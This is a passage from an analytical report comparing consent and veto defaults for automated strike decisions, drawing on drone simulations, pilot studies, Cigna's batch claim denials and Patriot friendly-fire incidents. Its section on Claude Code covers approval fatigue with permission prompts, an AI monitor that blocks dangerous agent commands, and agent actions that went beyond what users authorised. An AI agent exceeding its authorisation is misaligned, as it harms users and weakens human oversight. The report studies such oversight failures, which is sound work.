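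Cummings and Mitchell used the waiting times to estimate how many drones one operator could handle. They started from an existing formula in which the number of vehicles is

N = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a drone can operate acceptably without help, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to help it. If a drone can run alone for 100 seconds and then needs 25 seconds of attention, one operator can handle five. This calculation assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waits to the interaction time. If each drone also waits 25 seconds for the operator to notice it or become free, the estimate falls from five to three.

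In the busier session, including the waits lowered the estimates of operator capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The drop was 36% under the veto design, so even when the software did the firing, operators lost considerable capacity because they failed to notice problems. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit and warn that the small number of participants restricts how far their results apply.

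Capacity here refers to keeping drones on their missions. If a commander gave each operator more drones because a veto design had raised the capacity estimate, each operator would also have more strikes to check. In the earlier model, r would fall, and more unexamined strikes would go ahead under a veto design.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed several experiments and found that operators could handle four or five vehicles when mission decisions needed their consent. Operators could handle eight to 12 when a veto design applied to mission or navigation decisions. However, the reviewers themselves assigned levels of automation to the studies, which were not designed to compare those levels.

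The individual studies suggest that automated navigation explains much of the increase. In the experiment with 12 vehicles, operators supervised Tomahawk missiles that flew and navigated themselves, but mission decisions still needed consent. The experiment with 11 vehicles was about air traffic control, which involves no strike decisions. Ruff and colleagues gave each participant at most four aircraft, so their study could not have shown a higher capacity. A force could apparently let one person supervise more drones by automating flight and navigation while still requiring approval for each strike.

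### A comparison with almost no silence

Reynolds compared the two defaults much more closely at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. The 24 participants were students of flying, air traffic control or human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Each flew one mission under each design, in random order, on a simulator that the Air Force Research Laboratory had supported. On each mission, the drone took 15 images of ground vehicles, and software that was right 80% of the time drew a red box around those it identified as threats.

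Participants could correct the boxes before accepting or rejecting the image. Under the consent design, the software did not process the image until they answered. Under the veto design, it processed the image after 15 seconds unless they intervened, and a "hold" button restarted the countdown. Participants also had to respond to intruding aircraft and to a light that showed the drone's condition.

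Average accuracy was 95.5% under consent and 95.6% under veto. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about two percentage points either way, so a large difference is unlikely under these conditions. Participants took 3.5 seconds per image under consent and 3.7 under veto, a difference that was also not statistically significant. No participant let the countdown run out more than once.

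Because r was almost 1, the earlier model predicts nearly the same results from the two designs if the default does not alter people's judgement. The experiment supports that prediction and suggests that the default had no noticeable effect on judgement here. But the conditions gave it little chance to have one. Threats differed from other vehicles in colour, and participants reported that most images were easy to judge at a glance and that looking longer at the others did not help. A $100 prize for the top performer also encouraged quick, attentive answers. Most participants found the veto option more of a nuisance than a help.

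Accuracy also combines two kinds of error. Accepting a harmless vehicle as a threat lowers the score as much as rejecting a real threat, although the first error resembles a wrong strike and the second a missed one. Some participants said they would not risk targeting a friendly vehicle even when they had little doubt. Such caution could change the balance between the two errors without changing the overall score.

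Reynolds found no significant effect of the students' training either. The flying students were right 97.5% of the time, the air traffic control students 91.1% and the human factors students 98.0%. All were fairly inexperienced, so experienced pilots or controllers might perform differently.

Participants seem to have stayed silent more often in an earlier study by Wasson (2005), which used the same missions. Different people tested each design, and the top prize was only $20. Reynolds reports accuracy of 89% under consent and 88% under veto, with an average time per image of 4.6 seconds under consent and 6.0 under veto. Reynolds attributes the longer time to participants leaving images to the software, which had to wait the full 15 seconds.

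A rough calculation supports this explanation. If participants who answered took 4.6 seconds under either design, leaving about 13% of images to the countdown would raise the average to 6.0 seconds. Decisions on those images would be correct only 80% of the time, which would lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point, the difference Wasson found. A gap that small could also be due to chance.

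### Later Air Force experiments

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises research supported by the Air Force Research Laboratory between 2008 and 2013. The participants planned routes, assigned tasks to drones and analysed images, but did not approve strikes. In one experiment, they took longer to complete a routing task when the software did more of it, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions.

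In a later experiment, participants checked less carefully, and some missed an error that followed a run of correct routes when the software did more of the routing. The software's reliability affected their performance less when they did more of the work themselves. The two levels of automation differed in how many steps the software carried out, so the default alone cannot explain the result. But under a veto design, a reviewer who stopped checking after a run of accurate nominations would let the next wrong one through.

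Ruff and Calhoun also found that automating one task could affect performance on another. People who had to assign a task to a drone and then plan its route did better when the two steps were automated to a similar degree. When the levels differed, they sometimes acted on a mistaken belief about what the software would do. A targeting system that used a veto design for rocket launchers and a consent design for buildings could cause the same confusion, and a reviewer might allow a strike by staying silent in the belief that this would stop it.

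Another experiment let participants choose how much of the image analysis to automate. Highly extraverted people tended to choose a veto design, while less extraverted people tended to choose a consent design. People might choose differently for strikes than for image analysis in a simulator. Still, if reviewers could set their own default, what happened to an unanswered nomination might depend on who was on duty.

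The laboratory also tried adjusting the level of automation to the operator's performance. People analysed images faster and more accurately this way than with a fixed level. But in a comparison with 24 participants, changing the level at set times worked about as well as changing it in response to performance, so the changes may have helped simply by keeping people alert. The experiment does not settle this, because the two groups had different numbers of changes.

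### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared the designs most directly do not agree on which is better.

| Experiment | What the default applied to | Software accuracy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper | The whole job of supervising up to four aircraft | 95% or 100% | Consent did better |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Arming and firing at scheduled targets | Followed the schedule, but could fire at cancelled targets | Veto had the best scores; effect on wrong strikes unknown |
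| Wasson | Identifying vehicles in images | 80% | Similar accuracy; answers took longer under veto |
| Reynolds | Identifying vehicles in images | 80% | No significant difference |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies use the word "consent". Cummings and Mitchell treat the active level in their experiment as the nearest equivalent to consent, and contrast its poor results with the good ones Ruff and colleagues found. But the active group could accept or refuse only scheduling advice, so its low scores are weak evidence about how a consent design would work for strikes.

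Workload matters because it affects how many decisions go unanswered. Reynolds's participants had time to answer nearly everything, so the default hardly ever took effect. The operators with four armed drones had much more to do, and automatic firing could hit targets they would otherwise have missed. Ruff and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well, since consent did better with up to four aircraft. Perhaps their participants also answered most proposals, and having to approve each one kept them better informed.

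The choice of scoring method also influenced which design looked better. Mitchell and colleagues gave most of their points for completed strikes, and automatic firing completes more of them. Reynolds scored the accuracy of identification, which a default can change only when people leave images unanswered or alter their judgement. Neither score measures how many valid strikes each design adds for every additional wrong one, which is what a commander would most want to know.

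The effect of software reliability is harder to predict. Under a veto design, an operator's silence does less harm when the software is accurate, but people may also stop checking accurate software. In experiments by Dunlap (2006), described by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, software proposed targets and routes for up to eight armed drones, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and they attacked more non-targets when more of the task was automated. They made these wrong strikes even though it was a wait-for-approval design. Dunlap's final design limited each operator to four aircraft.

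These findings apply only partly to real strikes. The four-drone experiment gives the best evidence that operators under pressure fail to notice decisions they need to make, and real reviewers also have limited attention. But its targets came from an approved list, and its operators only had to remember which ones headquarters had cancelled. In Reynolds's study, the correct answer depended largely on colour. Someone deciding whether a truck is a rocket launcher may have to weigh conflicting evidence, and may trust a modern AI system more or less than participants trusted a simulated aid that was right 80% of the time. None of the error rates from these simulations can therefore be used as an estimate of d, the chance that a real reviewer objects to an invalid target.

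## How explicit approval becomes a formality

The operators in Dunlap's drone simulations attacked non-targets even though every attack required their approval. A consent design ensures that someone presses "yes" before a strike, but not that they have judged the target. In the earlier model, a reviewer can answer every nomination (r = 1) while d, the chance of objecting to an invalid target, drops close to zero.

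### Why reviewers stop checking

One reason approval becomes a formality is that reviewers rarely find errors when the software is accurate. Suppose a reviewer examines each nomination for 20 seconds and recognises 60% of the invalid ones. If one nomination in ten is invalid, the reviewer finds an error about every six minutes on average. If one in a thousand is invalid, finding an error takes more than nine hours. A reviewer who has worked all day without finding one will expect the next nomination to be valid, and will nearly always be right. Checking may still be worthwhile, since each wrong strike does as much harm as before.

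Reviewers also save time by approving nominations without examining them. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds to examine a nomination and two to approve it can clear eleven times as many this way. The reviewer benefits immediately, but if the approval was a mistake, the people near the truck are harmed.

Even a diligent reviewer cannot catch an error when the display leaves out the evidence of it. If the screen shows a cropped image and the label "rocket launcher", but not the earlier video of someone unloading vegetables, studying the screen for longer will not reveal the mistake.

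Some workflows also require a reason for a rejection but not for an approval. A reviewer with a slight doubt can approve in two seconds without having to justify it, while rejecting means spending a minute or two writing an explanation and possibly facing criticism if the target turns out to be valid.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong action

Airline pilots are highly trained, and in a real aircraft they risk their own lives if they approve a mistake. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots catch errors when automation needs their consent to act. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers give to crews. The pilots had to decide whether to approve what the automation proposed.

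Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance combined incompatible goals. For example, an aircraft might be unable to slow down while descending as steeply as the controller asked. In others, the automation was about to carry out the clearance inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the display. An earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), compares graphic and text displays.

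Pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing faults in how the automation carried out a clearance, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and spoken comments that the automation gave poor feedback and that pilots found it hard to predict what it would do.

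Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing more than a pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight management computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent. Their designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But the limits still apply if a controller only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check the instruments that should confirm the change they asked for and have no reason to look for another.

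Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Approving an action without understanding it can also make errors harder to correct later. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, probably an earlier report of the same research, in which software loaded digital clearances into the aircraft's computers. One clearance was to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's own. Pilots with automatic loading were less likely to notice the error. When the aircraft climbed instead, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

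A strike reviewer could make a similar mistake, approving a strike on the truck without noticing that the software has also moved the attack to an hour when the street is busy. But the study tested pilots only under consent, so it does not show that a veto design would have worked as well. It also put a conflict in every descent. Conflicts are rarer on real flights, so pilots may be less alert to them, although they may also take more care with passengers on board.

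### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, where a bad command can delete files or publish private data. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, long used a consent design by default, asking users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and attributes this partly to "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

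Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A programmer might reject a safe plan because it uses an unfamiliar library, while a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to object to.

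Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that attention fades with repetition, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who had seen only a few.

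The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than programmers usually do, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new default, auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks commands and blocks those that look dangerous. That model blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised, it missed 17%, and Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The experiment shows that an automated check can beat people who click through prompts, which is a much lower standard than beating people who read them.

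Many users had already stopped approving each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, according to Anthropic, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Commands that run without a prompt do not count towards the 97%. If users mostly exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts are for riskier commands than average, and users still approve nearly all of them.

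Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

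Users' reasons for interrupting support only part of this conclusion. In 32% of cases, they wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Users were evidently following the work, but they might not have caught a harmful command before it ran. Interrupting also differs from a veto design, in which the agent would announce each command and wait for an objection.

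Programmers can work this way because they can undo most mistakes. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A strike is irreversible, so the habits of experienced programmers are a poor guide to how officers should supervise strikes.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

The American health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for certain tests and treatments. If Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary for the diagnosis on the claim, it pays automatically. If not, the software proposes a denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign. This is a consent design in which the proposed action is a refusal to pay.

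Two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, investigated the process. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

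The easy approvals also increased the number of denials. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and a doctor had to review the claim, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. Batch signatures removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without review. It expected the change to produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, and it added the test. Quick approval could also increase the number of strikes, if targets that were once not worth an analyst's time become worth nominating.

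Cigna disputes this account and describes PxDx as simple code matching that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost procedures. According to the company, 94% of the claims checked this way are paid automatically, medical directors review the rest, and doctors have no incentive to deny claims. The check takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and Cigna says most patients face no extra cost.

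The 94% figure covers claims that never reached a doctor, so it is not an answer to the criticism of the doctors' review. Judging that review would require knowing how many proposed denials the doctors overruled, and neither Cigna's statement nor ProPublica's report gives that number.

Whether 1.2 seconds was enough depends on what the doctors were supposed to decide. It may have been enough if they only had to confirm whether two codes matched, which the software had already checked, but they would have had to open the file to judge whether a particular patient needed the test. A patient may need a test even when the codes don't match. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

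A lawsuit against Cigna raised the same issue. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and according to Courthouse News, Drozd rejected the view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

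At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

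### What a consent design still adds

These cases suggest that requiring consent may be no better than allowing a veto once approval has become a habit. The table uses the model to show when that is true, for the same hundred nominations, 10 of them invalid.

| What the reviewer does | Consent: valid and wrong strikes | Veto: valid and wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 80 nominations (the original example) | 68.4 and 3.2 | 86.4 and 5.2 |
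| Approves 80 without looking and does not reach the other 20 | 72 and 8 | 90 and 10 |
| Approves all 100 without looking | 90 and 10 | 90 and 10 |
| Is absent | 0 and 0 | 90 and 10 |

The two designs give the same result only when the reviewer answers every nomination. If a reviewer approves without looking but leaves some nominations unanswered, the wait-for-approval design still prevents some wrong strikes, but it is just as likely to block a valid strike as a wrong one.

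Requiring consent makes the greatest difference when no reviewer is present. Suppose a software fault at three in the morning marks every truck in a city as a rocket launcher. A veto design would begin the strikes when the first review window closes, whereas a consent design would hold them until a reviewer arrives and approves them, which leaves time for others to discover the fault. Batch approval removes much of this protection, because a reviewer who arrives at seven and approves fifty nominations at a time can release them all within seconds.

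A consent design also records who approved each decision. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's name, and reporters could count how many claims each doctor had denied. If Cigna had sent out denials automatically unless a doctor objected, most would have carried no doctor's name. Reviewers who expect to answer for an approval may also look more carefully, although signing does not seem to have slowed Cigna's doctors down.

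In a chain of approvals, approving a request without reading it can do more harm than not responding, because the approval makes a commander more likely to skip a further check. It can also put the blame for a wrong strike on an officer who had no realistic chance to examine the target.

### How to interpret an approval rate

A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good, that the reviewer is not reading them, or both. The table shows three invented workflows. In each, the reviewer answers all 1,000 proposals and approves 97% of them.

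| Workflow | Invalid proposals | Invalid ones refused | Valid ones refused | Invalid ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewer | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Inaccurate software, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 22 | 8 | 178 |
| Reviewer who refuses 3% at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

The number of wrong approvals ranges from 5 to 178, so the approval rate alone is a poor measure of safety. It becomes more useful once someone has independently measured how many proposals are invalid. A reviewer who refuses 3% of all proposals catches at most 30% of the invalid ones if 10% of proposals are invalid, but could be catching anywhere from none to all of them if only 1% are.

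Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. People probably had less to correct, because the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, according to Anthropic. But neither figure rules out that they were also watching less closely.

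Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short shows that the reviewer did not read it. A longer review time does not show that the reviewer read the material, because someone who keeps a nomination open for a minute may be studying it or talking to a colleague. The same caution applies to the short review times journalists have reported for strikes in Gaza.

Outcomes after an approval are better evidence, but they often come from an unusual group of cases. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reports that a congressional letter to the company cited an overturn rate of about 80% for appealed denials in a different kind of Cigna review. If that rate held for PxDx, appeals would show that 4% of all denials were wrong and 1% were right. The other 95% would remain unexamined, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to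 99%.

People killed in a mistaken strike cannot appeal, and their relatives may have no way to reach whoever approved it. An armed force therefore has to investigate a random sample of approved nominations itself, or add test nominations whose correct answers it already knows, to find out whether its reviewers are exercising judgement.

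## Weapons and safety systems that act unless someone stops them

Armed forces have used the veto design in air defence for decades. The speed of an incoming missile often limits how long a crew can think, whereas Cigna's doctors could have taken longer over each denial. After two mistaken strikes in 2003, public inquiries described what the operators saw and did.

### Why air defence acts on silence

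Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile 90 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second, and the defenders want to destroy it at least 15 kilometres from the site they are protecting. The missile reaches that distance after 50 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, it has to launch within 35 seconds of detection. If the software takes five of those seconds to classify the missile, the crew has 30 seconds to decide. These are round numbers, but the result is similar to an officer's figure for Patriot, the US Army's main missile-defence system. The officer, quoted by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, said operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage.

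Several missiles may also arrive together. Under a consent design, if the crew doesn't have time to approve an interception for each one, the rest continue to their targets, and nobody can intercept them later.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and is one of the sharpest critics of how the Army used the system's automation. But in *Patriot Wars* (2017), he accepts that defending against a large salvo clearly requires a high level of automation, because the salvo could overwhelm operators who had to take part in every engagement.

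Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system, Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone had given permission to start, Safeguard's computer mostly controlled the battle. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

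That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US Defense Department history, counts 20 false target detections by Patriots during the war. The batteries fired at some but not all of them, and the department found no evidence that they fired at any after 23 January, presumably because of equipment and software fixes. According to Hawley, the Army came home too confident in the automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

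### A Patriot engagement in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station staffed by a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications specialist. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen, such as the symbol for a ballistic missile.

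The battery also sends out an electronic query called "identification friend or foe", or IFF, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The software treats a missing answer as a sign that the object may be hostile, and it does so before any operator has had a chance to respond. An aircraft with a broken transponder therefore looks more like an enemy.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
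|---|---|---|
| The software classifies an object as a threat | The crew sees the symbol | The crew sees the symbol |
| The crew does nothing | No launch | Launch |
| The crew acts before launch | Authorises the engagement | Halts the engagement |
| The missile is in flight | The crew can abort it | The crew can abort it |

In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for the crew's approval before firing, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew vetoes. The time for review depends on the target's speed and distance, so it may be much shorter for some targets than for others. The crew has a second chance to veto by aborting the missile in flight, but the flight lasts only a few seconds.

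Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few chances for an operator to influence how the system conducts an engagement. Operators also have to be paying attention when a chance to intervene comes. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 losses described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Few missiles among many friendly aircraft

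During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot whose aircraft had detected a Patriot's radar mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

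Two of the 11 engagements were wrong strikes, a rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. The rate per engagement was high because real targets were rare, which is how a system that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still produce a large share of wrong strikes. The figure of one in 20,000 does not measure the software's accuracy, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

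### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. The battery queried the aircraft and got no answer. The crew then launched a missile in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

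A human most likely approved this strike, although the British inquiry does not name the engagement mode. The inquiry states that the crew launched the missile, had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and could have delayed firing. US Central Command likewise found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and was not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). However, the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", which might suggest that the system fired and the crew failed to stop it.

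The word "autonomous" causes some of the confusion. FlightGlobal reported that missing communications equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", which led the system to misclassify the Tornado. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) explains that the term meant the battery had no data link to its battalion headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which McCarthy thinks would have been too slow to check on a missile that seemed seconds away.

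Accounts of the time available also differ. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the decision, while the British inquiry gives one minute. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first radar track and the final classification. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the American advocacy group ARI, treats the ten seconds as the whole time from detection to impact and concludes that the operator was merely a witness. This account is hard to reconcile with the British findings.

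Even a full minute would have helped only a little, because the battery's crew had so little evidence against the software's classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query, which might have identified the aircraft. Its classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

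If the crew did approve the launch, the default never took effect. In the terms of the earlier model, the reviewer answered in time but did not recognise an invalid target. The default would have mattered if the crew had hesitated. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If so, the aircraft would have survived in semi-automatic mode because the system would not have fired without the crew's approval, but in automatic mode the system could have fired before the reclassification.

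### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, they had improvised an approval step for a system designed to fire unless someone vetoed it.

On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile to its battalion's command centre, and seconds later a second battery reported one too. According to a US Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators increasingly confident that the missile was real. No missile existed, and a Patriot interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

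The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. A second radar's report adds little if the radars can cause each other's errors. If their errors were independent and each radar was wrong one time in a hundred, both would be wrong only one time in ten thousand.

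Hawley and Central Command disagree about the order that led to the launch. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

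The accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley also considers it in practice an order to engage. They differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's version seems more convincing because it explains how the launch happened, and he led the Army's study of human performance in the two losses. If he is right, nobody approved the strike. The director removed the only barrier to a launch without realising that the system would now fire unless someone stopped it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* leaves this out, saying only that the misidentification prompted an operator to fire two missiles.

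The operators had little or no chance to object between the order and the launch, but they could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought the operators had enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers the board's view hindsight. He doubts the crew knew they had hit an aircraft, because they had fired at a false track and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18. Central Command announced it would not discipline anyone.

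| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software reported | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Engagement mode | Not named in the British inquiry | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| What people did | The crew launched the missile | The director ordered launchers to "ready"; accounts differ on whether this was meant as an order to fire |
| Chance to prevent the launch | Up to a minute, with little contrary evidence | Before the order; little or none after it |

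A veto design probably contributed directly to one of the two losses. Both involved what the Army Research Laboratory called automation bias, but the crew that fired on the Tornado could have made the same mistake whether the system waited for approval or fired unless vetoed.

### What changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired at no more friendly aircraft during the invasion, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles that they had to stop, so the outcome doesn't show how many missiles the stricter rule would have let through. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

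The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature named Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as having the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. One drawback in the F/A-18 case was that a single command both prepared the launchers and released the missile. A consent design needs a separate command for each step.

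The Army also rewrote software, added a new command centre to give operators a better picture of the airspace, and trained crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that friendly-fire losses, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested a package of these changes in 2006. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected standard, and the evaluators concluded that the new software required more skill than Army training provided. Eleven years later he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

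These results come from exercises designed to be difficult, so they do not show how often a Patriot would hit a friendly aircraft in war. Hawley also does not separate engagements in which a crew consented from those in which the system fired on its own. Still, more human involvement was evidently not enough to solve the problem.

The British recommendations included checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Either measure might have saved the Tornado, whatever mode the battery was in, because an aircraft whose transponder answers the query is less likely to be nominated as a target.

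### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range. Sari's legal analysis, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes how it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. The crew's main decision is when to switch on this automatic mode. Because Phalanx does not present each target to a person for a decision before firing, it is closer to level 7 of the automation scale than to the timed veto at level 6.

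The Aegis combat system covers a much larger area and can work under either default. It can cut the time from detection to firing to a few seconds, according to ARI, though supervisors can still intervene or override its choice of weapon for a target.

The deadliest mistaken strike by an Aegis ship was a human decision. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* recounts that the system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

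The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, sometimes on paper. During development, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued for displaying this rate, but lost. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft's altitude. Four minutes is far longer than a Patriot crew usually has, but the extra time could not make up for a display so easy to misread.

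### A system that pulls an aircraft out of a dive

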